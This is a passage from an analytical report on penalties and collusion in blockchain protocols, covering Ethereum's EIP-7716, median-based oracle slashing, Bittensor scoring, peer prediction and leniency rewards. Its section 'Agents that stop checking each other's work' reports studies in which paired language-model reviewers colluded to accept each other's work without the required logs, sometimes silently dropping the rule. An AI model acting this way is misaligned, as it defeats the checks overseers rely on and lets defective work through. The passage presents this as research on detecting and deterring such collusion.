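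If the 10 per cent stayed offline, the moving average would slowly catch up and the factor would fall to about 70 after one day, 56 after three days, 39 after 6.3 days and 17 after two weeks. The proposal's text describes a fall over roughly a day, but under its formula the factor would fall that quickly only if other validators came back online. If most of the group returned after 24 hours, offline stake would drop below the raised average and the factor would return to 1. A validator that stayed offline for two more days would then pay about $12 for them, the normal rate for being offline alone.

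The moving average also limits the total penalty. A validator that went offline in a 10 per cent outage and never came back would lose about 2 per cent of its stake through this mechanism. For a one-third outage, the limit is about 6.7 per cent.

### Why the 2024 draft charged almost nothing

The original version used a counter, N, in place of the moving average. Its factor was

min(4096 × m / N, 4)

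where m is the offline stake in the slot as a share of all stake. After each slot, N changed by the factor minus 1, and it could not fall below zero.

This rule fixes the total extra penalty in advance. N stops changing when the factor is 1, which happens when N equals 4096 × m. Each slot holds 1/32 of the stake, so a 10 per cent outage raises m by 0.1/32 and N has to rise by 12.8. In each slot, N rises by the amount by which the factor exceeds 1, so these amounts add up to 12.8 over the whole outage. A validator votes in one slot out of 32, so over the outage it would pay, on average, an extra 0.4 of a single missed-vote penalty, compared with the 225 votes it would miss in a day offline.

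Raising the limit from 4 to 256 would not help, because the same total of 12.8 would be used up in fewer slots. According to the 2026 reply to Buterin's post, the factor returned to 1 after about two minutes, and a validator caught in a day-long 10 per cent outage would have lost $6.17 under either limit. Increasing the constant of 4096 would raise the total, but the counter can fall by only 1 per slot. With a constant large enough to deter anyone, the counter would have stayed high for about eight months after a large outage, and a second outage in that time would have cost almost nothing extra.

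The flaw arose because the first version was designed to keep total penalties unchanged and only shift them from small operators to large ones. The revision drops that aim.

### Replaying four real outages

dapplion and colleagues applied both versions to records of four incidents on Ethereum. The multiples compare each validator's cost with the cost under the rules at the time.

| Incident | Peak offline stake | 2024 draft | 2026 revision | Time to earn the loss back |
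|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of finality, May 2023 | 69% | 1.16× | 79× | 1.9 days |
| Halt of Besu software, January 2024 | 12.4% | 1.04× | 3.4× | 4.3 hours |
| Bug in Nethermind software, January 2024 | 18.8% | 1.01× | 14× | 21 hours |
| Outage of Prysm software, December 2025 | 29.8% | 1.01× | 45× | 4.7 days |

The draft would have made almost no difference, even in the May 2023 incident that helped motivate it. The revised charges are modest in absolute terms because the outages were short. In the December 2025 outage, an operator that held 10 per cent of the stake and was offline for the full 4.5 hours would have lost about 2,400 ETH under the revised charges, compared with a few ETH under current rules.

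At least three of the four incidents began with faults in software that many operators use. The replay therefore shows that the rule penalises validators for shared weaknesses, whether or not they share an owner. The replay also assumes that operators don't change their behaviour in response to the rule. Nobody knows whether a penalty of this size would persuade them to use different software or data centres, and the 2026 reply to Buterin acknowledges that it has no rigorous model of their response.

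Ethereum has not adopted the proposal, EIP-7716. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the changes declined for Hegotá, a planned upgrade. *EF Protocol* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), which ranks 62 candidate changes, gives it an average grade of 0.83 out of 4 from six graders. The stated objections are that it complicates the penalty code, contributes nothing to priorities such as resistance to quantum computers, and would add to an upgrade that the Foundation wants to keep small. Wahrstätter and Buterin, two of the proposal's four authors, belong to a Foundation team that published its own preferences for the upgrade. The list of preferences, posted by Justin, Thomas and colleagues in a discussion thread also titled *EIP-8081*, does not mention EIP-7716, though they say it is incomplete. These decisions apply only to Hegotá, so EIP-7716 could be proposed again for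 a later upgrade.

### Which mistakes the rule avoids

The definition of "offline" protects validators that are running properly but whose votes are delayed. Most validators receive ready-made blocks from specialised builders through intermediaries called relays. In the 2024 discussion, one participant warned that a relay failure could leave slots empty and make healthy validators look absent, because votes must be included in blocks. The source part of a vote must be included within five slots to be on time, so a run of empty slots can make it late. The target part can arrive until the end of the next epoch. At the worst point in May 2023, validators with 5.3 per cent of the stake had a timely target vote but no timely source vote. The revised rule would not count these working validators as offline.

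This exception also protects operators whose software is right when most of the network is wrong. If a bug in the most popular software splits the network, validators on less common software may vote for a different target from the majority. As long as their source vote is correct and on time, they pay only the ordinary penalty. The exception also covers validators that vote for the wrong target because the first block of an epoch arrived late. In the replay data for normal conditions, 91 to 97 per cent of the online stake with the wrong target was voting in that first slot.

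Small operators often take longer to recover, because a company has engineers on call while a home operator may not look at the machine until the weekend. A rule that became harsher with every hour offline would penalise them most. In the December 2025 replay, validators that returned after 24 to 36 hours paid 1.5 times as much as those that returned after six to eight hours, compared with 4.7 times as much under current rules. The slower group paid about nine times what it would pay today, but most of the charge came at the start.

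The rule makes one kind of false positive unavoidable. A home operator whose machine happens to break during an unrelated group's outage gets the same penalty factor as the group. Six hours offline during a 40 per cent outage would cost that operator about three weeks of rewards. dapplion and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot identify who belongs to the group. They rejected a maximum factor of 512, partly because it would have raised the operator's loss to six weeks of rewards.

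### Would large operators change their behaviour?

*Analysis on "Correlated Attestation Penalties"* (Wahrstätter, 2024) tested Buterin's first formula on 40 days of votes, about 9.3 billion observations. That formula is related to the 2024 draft but simpler. Under it, large operators would have paid more in penalties than under existing rules, while solo operators and members of Rocket Pool, a network of small operators, would have paid less. Critics replied that the differences were too small to matter and that the formula could favour the wrong kind of large operator.

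Their main example was Lido, a staking service that spreads its stake among dozens of separate companies. In the backtest, Lido fared worse than some tightly run firms under one management. If that result held, a sensible response would be to move stake to a few excellent operators with backup machines in several places, which would make the infrastructure more varied but concentrate control. Wahrstätter suggested that a few poor performers within Lido might explain its result, but he did not break the data down by operator to check. He expected independent operators to do better in the long run.

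Buterin conceded that a staking company could diversify its equipment without giving up control, but argued that doing so would cost money and so reduce its advantage over individuals. A home operator answered that equipment is only a small part of that advantage. A large company writes its monitoring and recovery software once and can copy it to any number of sites, while an individual has to do the work alone. The penalty would therefore narrow the gap in costs but probably not close it.

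Participants in both discussions also said that validators in Africa and South America miss more votes because few other validators are nearby. One feared that the protocol would treat a whole region as one failing group. Wahrstätter argued that regions with few validators could not produce a large correlated failure by themselves. The 2026 version addresses the concern more directly, since a late vote normally still meets the target deadline.

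When the Nethermind bug struck in January 2024, affected operators had to choose before anyone knew which software was right, as one participant in the discussion of Wahrstätter's analysis pointed out. They could keep running Nethermind and lose money if it was wrong, or switch to the more common software and risk helping to finalise an invalid chain if Nethermind was right. Higher penalties for being offline make switching more attractive. Wahrstätter replied that, over time, operators would prefer less common software because its failures draw smaller penalties. That may be true before a crisis, but it doesn't help an operator deciding during one. The revision doesn't remove the pressure to switch either, since in the replay it charged the validators that went offline 14 times the existing penalty.

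In 2026, another participant objected that every version of this approach charges validators based on a proxy for concentration. Independent bystanders pay, this person argued, while an owner who hides a shared weakness behind varied-looking accounts escapes until that weakness causes a failure. The reply was that an open network cannot check identities, so some guesswork is unavoidable, and that even faking diversity costs an operator money. This defence is reasonable for a small penalty for being offline, but it would be a weak basis for taking someone's whole bond.

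### When a penalty becomes a weapon

A correlation penalty also makes knocking other validators offline more damaging. The same critic described it as a bounty the protocol sets on causing a shared failure. An attacker who found a flaw in popular software could exploit it to impose losses on thousands of unrelated validators. The reply was that large losses would push operators to repair such weaknesses before someone used them for something worse, which assumes that operators can find them first.

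The attacker's profit depends partly on what happens to the penalties its victims pay. dapplion and colleagues would destroy the money, as Ethereum does with its existing penalties. If the protocol instead shared it among validators that stayed online, a day-long outage of 10 per cent of the stake would create a pool of about 9,000 ETH. An operator with 30 per cent of all stake would hold a third of the stake still online, so it would receive about 3,000 ETH for causing the outage. Destroying the money removes that gain, although the operator may still win over its rival's customers. The market of 1,000 agents would face the same problem if it paid slashed bonds to the remaining participants.

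Attackers could also try to raise the moving average before a planned failure. To halve the factor for a future 10 per cent outage, they would have to keep about 5 per cent of all stake offline for weeks, publicly and at their own expense. Block producers could try leaving out their rivals' votes, but a vote counts as missing only if no block includes it by its target deadline. Keeping it out that long requires lasting control of block production.

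The inactivity leak presents a more serious theoretical risk because it can shift power to attackers. Pavloff and colleagues study a network split into two halves that cannot communicate. In each half, validators on the other side count as absent and lose stake. Attackers who can reach both halves can vote in each of them in alternate epochs. Over two epochs, their inactivity score rises by 3 (4 for the missed epoch, minus 1 for the other), while an absent validator's score rises by 8. Honest validators on the far side therefore lose stake faster, and the attackers' share of what remains grows. In some scenarios it passes one-third, and the network's safety guarantee no longer holds. In others, the attackers cause the two halves to finalise conflicting chains sooner. The researchers consider both outcomes unlikely in practice because the conditions would have to last so long.

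EIP-7716 shifts far less voting power than a long inactivity leak, but any penalty on voting collateral shifts some. If the market's validators lost large parts of their stake whenever a data centre failed, a coalition that stayed online would gain voting power without buying more stake.

Penalties can also create a threat inside a staking pool. On Polkadot, people called nominators back validators with their own tokens. Parity describes extortion in which someone runs many validators, attracts nominations and then threatens to get the nominators slashed. Removing nominators' liability would end that threat but leave much less stake to slash. *DAP staking changes significantly reduced Polkadot's security*, a critique of a 2026 change of this kind, puts the slashable stake, including nominators' tokens, at about 224 million tokens. Supporters of the change rely instead on validators' own stake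 and the future rewards they would forfeit, which together come to about 12.5 million.

### Coordination that leaves every validator online

Validators that collude have no reason to go offline, so EIP-7716 would not charge them anything extra. If 40 of the market's validators agreed to leave out every accusation against themselves, they could all still vote on time and keep a penalty factor of 1. If a flood then cut off 30 honest validators, those 30 would pay the correlation penalty.

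Bloc voting escapes penalties in the same way, because every vote is valid and none is missing. On Ethereum, the next validator in line can discard a block that received votes from less than 40 per cent of the validators assigned to its slot. *Diseconomies of Scale* explains how a large operator could have all its validators vote for its own block and never help to discard it. The operator could then publish late at less risk than a small operator, giving it more time to collect profitable transactions.

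A detector that looks for operators whose validators favour their own blocks could flag operators that aren't colluding. *On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* observes that operators should do best with their own blocks even without coordinating, because machines in the same place receive those blocks first. Penalising validators for voting alike would therefore punish many operators for the location of their equipment.

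Ethereum is dealing with excluded transactions separately. The Ethereum Foundation ranks a change called FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, as one of two essential parts of Hegotá. Under FOCIL, several validators list transactions they have seen, and others vote against a block that leaves out eligible ones without a valid reason. This lets users get a transaction into the chain when block builders refuse it, without anyone having to prove the builders colluded. For the market of 1,000 agents, where accusations have to reach the chain within a challenge window, such a rule would be more useful than a penalty for failing together.

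### What prices and reports would need

The factor in EIP-7716 multiplies an existing penalty. A validator that misses a vote has failed at its task whether or not others missed it too, but a seller that charges 8 cents has not failed at anything, so there is no penalty to multiply. If the protocol penalised a price only because other sellers charged it, similarity would be both the offence and the reason for increasing the penalty. Sellers whose costs rose together would then pay the largest penalties.

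The moving average would also work badly for prices. Missed votes are rare and outages are sudden, so an outage stands out against a slow average, but a price cartel can last for months. If the protocol measured the share of sellers charging above some limit, with the same half-life of 6.3 days, only about 1 per cent of the original excess would remain after six weeks. The 40 sellers' high price would have become the normal level. A fixed reference would avoid this, but setting it would require an estimate of competitive prices, which a market does not have.

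Reports are closer to votes. The contract can see when one of the 21 reporters fails to submit a freight rate by the deadline, so a correlation penalty could apply to missing reports with little change. For false reports, someone would first have to establish the true rate or an acceptable range around it. *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS* describes a related rule for builders that promise the contents of a block and then fail to make them available. After each slot, the penalty p changes to

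p + η(y − α)

within fixed limits, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerated failure rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With a tolerated rate of 1 per cent, one failure raises the penalty by as much as 99 successes lower it. This rule responds to how often failures happen and does not need to know who caused them, but it does need a clear yes or no for each one. "This report was false" would serve only after someone had settled what was true.

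EIP-7716's formula is also harder to apply to a small panel, where one failure is a large share of the total. Ethereum has so many validators that one failure barely changes the total, but one reporter out of 21 is 4.8 per cent of the panel, so a single honest mistake would multiply the penalty by about 37. If the basic penalty for a false report were $10, that reporter would lose about $374. The market could ignore the first two false reports in each round, much as Solana's draft formula ignores small incidents, and the lone reporter would then lose only $10. Eleven reporters that submitted the same false rate would still reach the maximum factor of 256 and lose $2,560 each, even if they had all relied in good faith on one broker's faulty feed.

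## How can coordinated false reports be caught when the truth is not on the chain?

The market's contract can't check a freight rate itself, so the usual method is to compare the 21 reports with one another and penalise any reporter whose report is too far from the median. This works only while honest reporters are in the majority or hold most of the stake.

### When honest reporters become the outliers

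Some systems use the stake-weighted median of the reports. To find it, the contract sorts the reports from lowest to highest, adds up the reporters' stakes in that order, and picks the report at which the running total reaches half of the total stake.

Suppose shipping a container really costs about $2,000, and insurance contracts pay out if the published rate exceeds $2,500. The contract slashes anyone whose report is more than 10 per cent from the median. A coalition reports $2,600.

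| Report | Made by | Stake, case 1 | Running total | Stake, case 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,980 | Honest reporters | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| $2,000 | Honest reporters | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| $2,020 | Honest reporters | 20% | 60% | 15% | 45% |
| $2,600 | Coalition | 40% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| **Published rate** | | **$2,020** | | **$2,600** | |

If the coalition holds 40 per cent of the stake, its number is 29 per cent above the median and it loses its bonds. If it holds 55 per cent, its number becomes the median. The insurance then pays out, and the honest reporters lose their bonds because their numbers are 22 to 24 per cent below the published rate. If the contract shares slashed bonds among the remaining reporters, the coalition collects those too.

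A median is still much safer than an average. If the contract used an average weighted by stake, the 40 per cent coalition could report $3,300 and push the rate to $2,521. With a median, a minority can move the rate only within the range of honest reports. In the first case, the coalition moved the rate from $2,000 to $2,020, which would matter only to an insurance contract with a threshold between those two values.

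Penalties for outliers also change what honest reporters do. If a port closes and the true rate jumps to $2,800, the first reporter to submit the new rate is an outlier. That reporter would be safer repeating last hour's rate until others react.

### How Bittensor scores work that nobody can verify

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, uses a stake-weighted median for a harder problem. Each of its subnets is a market for one kind of task, such as answering text prompts. Participants called miners do the work, and scorers rate it. Bittensor calls the scorers "validators", but they judge miners' work, not blocks. The problem is harder because a contract can't check whether a score is right, and two honest scorers may disagree.

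In *BitTensor*, the network's white paper, Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021) warned that a "cabal" of participants could give one another high scores and collect newly issued tokens without doing anything useful. They proposed paying less to anyone the majority doesn't trust, and claimed this would resist collusion by up to 50 per cent of the network's stake. In their short simulation, a cabal that began with 49 per cent of the stake had 41 per cent after 11 rounds and almost nothing after 100.

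The network has since replaced that formula with a method called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the steps:

1. Each scorer submits a list of scores, one for each miner, that add up to 1.
2. For each miner, the blockchain finds the highest score that scorers with at least half the stake support. If Sᵢ is scorer i's share of the stake and Wᵢⱼ its score for miner j, this benchmark is the largest w for which the Sᵢ of all scorers with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w add up to at least κ, normally 0.5.
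3. The blockchain cuts any higher score down to the benchmark, which Bittensor calls clipping.
4. Each miner's reward is proportional to the sum of its clipped scores, weighted by stake.
5. Each scorer receives a claim on a miner's earnings in proportion to its stake times its clipped score for that miner. The claim moves only 10 per cent of the way to its new value each round, which rewards scorers who spot a good miner early.

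Suppose honest scorers give an honest miner 0.8 and the coalition's miner 0.2, while the coalition gives its own miner 1 and the honest miner 0. If the claims have fully adjusted, the results are as follows.

| | Coalition has 40% of stake | Coalition has 55% of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for the honest miner | 0.8 | 0 |
| Benchmark for the coalition's miner | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share of miner rewards paid to the coalition's miner | 29% | 100% |
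| Share of scorer rewards paid to the coalition | 12% | 86% |

Without clipping, the miner backed by the 40 per cent coalition would receive 52 per cent of the miner rewards. Clipping reduces this to 29 per cent, which is still more than the 20 per cent the honest scorers thought it deserved. The coalition still gains because it gives the honest miner a score of zero, and clipping lowers high scores but doesn't raise low ones.

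In Bittensor, a coalition of dishonest scorers loses influence because others receive more of the new tokens. The paper calls this slashing, but its formulas don't subtract any stake. In the example, the coalition holds 40 per cent of the stake and gets about 21 per cent of all rewards, so its share of the stake falls gradually. This may discourage a coalition that plans to stay for years, but it would do little to discourage one that needs only a single false freight rate to be accepted.

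The protection is also weaker than the 50 per cent figure suggests. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them scorers, to find how much of the useful work honest participants must do to keep 60 per cent of the stake. They needed to do 60 per cent if scorers on the same side all agreed, but 73 per cent if individual scores typically varied by 40 per cent of the average. The share rises because false scores are harder to detect when honest scorers disagree. Bittensor therefore acknowledges that someone with 40 per cent of the stake who does at least 30 per cent of the useful work could gain a majority over time.

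Requiring more agreement doesn't solve this. Raising κ to 0.6 leaves honest scorers with less than 60 per cent of the stake unprotected, even if they do all the useful work.

### How few wallets hold half the stake

The 50 per cent limit is reassuring only if half the stake is hard to assemble. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured this with daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In over half of the subnets, less than 1 per cent of wallets could together reach 51 per cent of the stake, which means four wallets or fewer in a subnet of 500.

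A few large holders could therefore set the benchmark in many subnets, and a rule that penalises disagreement with the majority would penalise anyone who disagreed with them. Holdings were less concentrated in larger and older subnets, so a new market would probably be most vulnerable soon after launch.

The real concentration may be higher, because one owner can hold several wallets. But a large wallet may hold stake delegated by many people, who could move it elsewhere if the holder misbehaved. Lui and Sun's data end the day before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so the figures may no longer describe the network.

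They also found that stake predicted rewards much better than performance did. The correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 among scorers, while the correlation between trustworthiness score and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30 among miners. One of their proposals is to cap the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile, which would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority. Like other per-account limits, the cap fails if a holder splits its stake across several wallets.

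### Copying the consensus

A scorer can also earn rewards without judging any work. Scores are public, so it can calculate the current stake-weighted median and submit that. According to Bittensor, well-designed copying pays more per token staked than honest scoring, because honest scorers sometimes disagree, while the copier's scores stay near the middle.

Scorers who copy the current median make a coalition's work easier, even if they aren't colluding with anyone. If honest scorers hold 30 per cent of the stake, a coalition holds 25 per cent and copiers hold the other 45 per cent, the copiers will support whichever group sets the current median. A false score that becomes the consensus once may then persist.

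The remedy is to hide scores until they are out of date. In the current version, described in Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the chain stores each scorer's submission in encrypted form, and nobody, including the scorer, can open it until a public randomness service called Drand releases the key. In earlier versions, scorers revealed their own submissions, so some could wait to see what others had revealed before deciding whether to do the same, which automatic decryption now prevents.

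Hiding scores fails when they change slowly, because last week's consensus is still a good guess at the current one. Bittensor's main advice is to keep demanding improvement from miners so that the scores keep changing. Each subnet's owner decides whether to hide scores, and in August 2026 hiding was still off by default.

Bittensor has also changed how quickly a scorer's claims adjust. Its *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a version that gives each pair of scorer and miner its own rate of adjustment, instead of using one rate for the whole subnet. Subnets have begun to adopt it. The change affects how fast rewards follow a scorer's judgement, but the consensus still depends on who holds the stake.

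In the shipping market, encrypted reports would stop a lazy reporter from waiting for the other 20 and submitting their median. They would also make it harder for a minority coalition to place its reports just below the top of the honest range, but they would not stop eleven reporters who had agreed on a number beforehand.

### Paying for informative reports

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward a report for being informative about other people's reports, so no one needs to know the truth. Paying for agreement alone would reward reporters who all give the same answer every time. A common version therefore subtracts the agreement that reporters would reach without looking at the question.

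Suppose the market also asks reporters whether particular ports are congested. The contract pairs two reporters at random and pays each of them

$1 × (M − N)

where M is 1 if they gave the same answer about the same port, and N is 1 if the first reporter's answer about one port matches the second's answer about a different port. Both are otherwise 0.

If half of all ports are congested and each reporter's check is right 90 per cent of the time, two honest reporters agree about the same port with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. Their reports on two different ports match 50 per cent of the time. Each therefore earns the difference, 32 cents on average. Two reporters who always answer "congested" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Two who guess at random also earn nothing on average, because they match half the time in both.

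With two possible answers, no strategy that relies only on each reporter's own checks can earn more than 32 cents. But a coalition can base its answers on something else that all its members see. For example, they could answer "congested" whenever a port's reference number is even. They would then agree about the same port every time and about different ports half the time, so each would earn 50 cents, more than for honest answers, by giving worthless answers that require no work.

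A more complicated formula can't fully solve this if it uses only the reports. The coalition could add random errors until its answers had exactly the same pattern as honest answers, and the contract would then have to pay the same for both.

The scheme gives some protection while enough reporters stay honest. A coalition member earns nothing on average when paired with an honest reporter, because the reference number is unrelated to congestion. If coalition members make up a share f of a member's possible partners, the member earns 50f cents on average. This is more than the 32 cents a reporter earns when everyone is honest only if f is above 64 per cent. If an honest check costs 10 cents, the threshold falls to 44 per cent.

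The coalition is easier to keep together than to start. If the other members already follow the reference numbers, a member who switches to honest reporting earns 32 cents only when paired with an honest reporter. If we ignore the cost of checking, staying earns the member more once f passes 39 per cent. A protocol can therefore limit this kind of collusion by adding reporters it trusts, but it still needs some honest source outside the coalition.

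### One oracle's rules for honest mistakes

A wrong report may be a lie, a typing error or the result of a faulty feed. EO's *On-chain-Subjective Slashing Framework*, a design document from an oracle network, proposes rules for distinguishing them. Its stated aims include deterring false reports, sparing honest mistakes, and not discouraging anyone from reporting a sudden change. It sets no amounts or thresholds, so it doesn't show how such a penalty system performs.

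EO would put a suspicious report through a series of tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. Each test can clear the report, find it false or be inconclusive, in which case EO would apply the next test. EO prioritises precision at every stage, so its findings of fraud should seldom be wrong, even if some false reports get through.

- **Fixed limits** flag a report that is impossible or has moved too far since the last round. Unlike a comparison with the other reports, these can work even when most reporters are lying.
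- **Comparison with other reports** flags outliers, but EO acknowledges that it gives no defence against a dishonest majority.
- **Statistical tests** look for patterns over time. An honest reporter should be above the published value about as often as below it.
- **Human judgement** comes last. A committee can vote, a randomly chosen validator can check the report, or anyone in the network can post a bond and challenge it.

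In the shipping market, a report of $2,600 an hour after a published rate of $2,000 might break a fixed limit. A closed port could explain the increase, however, so the contract should leave the question open and have a reviewer call some brokers. If all 21 reports jump at once, comparing them with one another no longer helps. EO notes that after an abrupt jump either the old or the new published value may be unreliable, and suggests calculating an alternative value for comparison.

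Reporters with a good record get some protection. For minor faults, or where nobody can show intent, EO would lower a reporter's rating instead of taking stake. A lower rating would reduce the reporter's future influence and income. For some faults, the protocol would take stake only after the rating fell below a set level. A reporter that typed $200 instead of $2,000 once would keep its bond, but would lose it if it made the same mistake every week.

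A coalition can exploit the same allowance for mistakes. Eleven reporters with spotless records could submit one false rate, collect on their insurance and accept a lower rating. The allowance should therefore depend on how much money the report affects and whether the reporter or its owner stood to gain. EO's ratings also measure accuracy partly by closeness to the published value, so a coalition that controlled that value would improve its own ratings by lying.

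### Agents that stop checking each other's work

EO's last test assumes that reviewers actually check. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, September 2026) studies what language-model agents do as reviewers. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and extends it.

Two agents work together over ten episodes. In each, both complete a task, such as finding a bug in some code, and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. The logs typically have 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the only permitted verdict is to reject. Each verdict that matches the true quality of the work earns both agents 10 points. After every episode, they learn whether their verdicts were right and write private notes for later.

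Across ten models, pairs accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of runs. The Polish newspaper report *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, published by Rzeczpospolita, says of the same study that both agents did so in 66 per cent of all episodes and that it became the norm in 79 per cent of runs. Some pairs agreed to it openly, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in 90 per cent of attempts. In others, one agent gave in first and the other followed, or both relaxed the rule separately without saying so.

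Luo and colleagues attribute this to the reward. If an agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). Their base model's work was correct in 87 per cent of cases, so accepting it earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule required, earned 1.3.

Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero when the researchers paid agents for accepting work, whether or not it was right. The newspaper takes this to mean that agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way to judge the work accurately. If so, the points influenced the agents partly because they seemed to show which verdicts were correct. This result comes from one model, and others may respond differently.

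The experiment's rule was extreme because no agent could follow it and still approve good work. Accepting a summary was fairly sensible, and most of the work the agents accepted was sound. But the habit also let bad work through. In tests that included settings where the full log could be sent, the base model in Luo and colleagues' study rejected only 25 per cent of defective work.

This is awkward for a protocol that penalises reviewers only when the work they approved turns out to be bad. Suppose a reviewer gains $1 for a correct verdict and loses $1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty for approving bad work. By Luo and colleagues' formula, the extra penalty must exceed

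(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

dollars before approving without checking becomes less profitable than rejecting. That is about $11 when 87 per cent of the work is correct, $36 at 95 per cent and $196 at 99 per cent. The better the workers are, the harder it is to deter careless reviewers.

A more reliable approach is to reward verdicts that are based on evidence. Luo and colleagues trained a model with a rule that gave 0 for rejecting without the log and −1 for accepting without it. Once the log had arrived, a right verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Joint acceptance without the log fell from 65 to 1 per cent, with no detectable loss in the agents' own task performance. The market can't retrain other people's agents, but its contract could pay reviewers by a similar rule and let them answer "could not verify" without a penalty. This would require signed logs, which still wouldn't show whether the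 reviewer had read them.

### What happens after the habit forms

A later experiment suggests that penalties may come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) took 45 pairs that had already started accepting unverified work and changed one condition at a time. The three models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
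| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message that names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the rates at which both agents accepted without the log. The penalty alone had no statistically significant effect. An explanation helped a great deal with one model, so a slashing contract should at least state which rule the agent broke. The penalties were points in a game, whereas an owner who lost $10,000 might shut down or reprogram the agent regardless of what the agent had learned.

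The most effective change was making it possible for the agents to follow the rule. When Cahyono let them send complete logs, agents that had been accepting work without evidence caught 133 of 135 planted faults. This suggests checking that an oracle's honest reviewers can get the evidence they need before penalising them for not having it.

### Choosing between audits, random reviewers and delay

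A protocol can still catch a false report that most reporters support if it brings in evidence from outside the group.

The market could audit some reports against a trusted source, such as a quote from an established broker. If a quote costs $50, checking 1 per cent of the hourly freight rates would cost about $4,400 a year. The contract should pick the rounds at random after the reports are in. A coalition that lied every hour for a week would have an 82 per cent chance of being audited at least once, but one that lied only once would have a 1 per cent chance. Since a single false rate can trigger the insurance, the market should audit every round on which a large payout depends and use random audits for the rest. An audit is as likely to catch a 55 per cent coalition as a 5 per cent one, provided that the coalition hasn't bribed the broker.

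Assigning reviewers at random costs less because it needs no trusted source, but it offers little protection against a large coalition. If a coalition controls 400 of the 1,000 agents, it will hold a majority on about 17 per cent of panels of 21, or roughly four panels a day. With panels of 101, the share falls below 2 per cent. If the coalition controls 550 agents, however, the larger panels raise its chance of a majority from about two-thirds to about 85 per cent.

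Random assignment also prevents two agents from building up an understanding over many rounds, but it is less useful against agents that have each learned not to bother checking. It would have helped in the paired-agent experiments, where neither Luo and colleagues' base model nor Cahyono's newcomers accepted work without the log in their first episode. However, when Cahyono replaced one partner and stopped the reward, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, joint acceptance returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and in most or all of the runs with the other two models.

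For some questions, the contract can wait until the truth is known. A vessel's docking time becomes public when it docks, and paid invoices eventually show what containers cost to ship. If the contract held both the insurance payout and the reporters' bonds until then, a false majority would gain nothing by winning the initial vote. The delay would barely affect the reporters, because an agent in this market serves on a panel about every other day and keeps its bond locked anyway. It would mostly hurt honest insurance customers, who might have to wait a month for money they needed at once. The contract could pay them a small part immediately and the rest on settlement.

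Someone still has to report the final figure to the chain, and some oracles let token holders vote when reporters dispute it. But an old invoice is easier to check than a rate that exists only in brokers' current quotes. Waiting does not help with questions that never get a definite answer, such as whether one AI-written text is better than another. For those, the market would have to pay for audits by trusted people or agents, or limit how much money depends on any one score.

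## Can members of a coalition be paid to report it?

Members of a coalition know things that no auditor can read from the chain, such as who proposed the price of 8 cents and who agreed to it. Competition authorities get this kind of information through leniency programmes, which waive the fine for the first member to confess. A protocol could let the first member to report keep its bond and receive part of the others' bonds. Each member would then have a reason to report before another member did.

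### When reporting beats silence

Suppose D and E are the only sellers at a port and have agreed to keep their prices high. Each expects to gain $3,000, with a 10 per cent chance that the detector catches them both without a report and takes the $10,000 bond each has posted. The first to report keeps its bond and receives half of the other's. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. A report ends the agreement before either seller earns anything from it.

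| | E stays silent | E reports |
|---|---|---|
| **D stays silent** | $2,000 each | D loses $10,000, E gains $5,000 |
| **D reports** | D gains $5,000, E loses $10,000 | Each loses $2,500 on average |

D does better by reporting whatever E does, and the same is true of E. If B is the bond, G the gain from colluding, p the chance of detection and s the share of the other bond paid to the reporter, this holds whenever

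sB > G − pB

If the expected gain were $8,000, silence would be worth $7,000 and reporting only $5,000, so each seller would stay silent as long as it trusted the other to do the same. In a coalition of n members, the reward rises to s(n − 1)B, so a member of a larger coalition has more to gain by reporting it.

### Two clouds and three contracts

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applies this logic to outsourced computing. A client that cannot check a long computation pays two cloud companies to do it and compares their answers. The comparison fails if both return the same wrong answer, which they can produce without doing the computation. A trusted third party can repeat the computation to settle a dispute, but charges more than both clouds together.

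The first contract makes each cloud lock a deposit. A cloud that cheats alone loses its deposit, and the honest cloud receives what is left of it after the third party's fee. Suppose the client pays each cloud $10, the work costs a cloud $6, the third party charges $25 and the deposit is $35.

| One cloud's profit | The other is honest | The other sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computes honestly | $4 | $14 |
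| Sends the agreed wrong answer | −$35 | $10 |

Honesty pays more in both columns as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, here $31.

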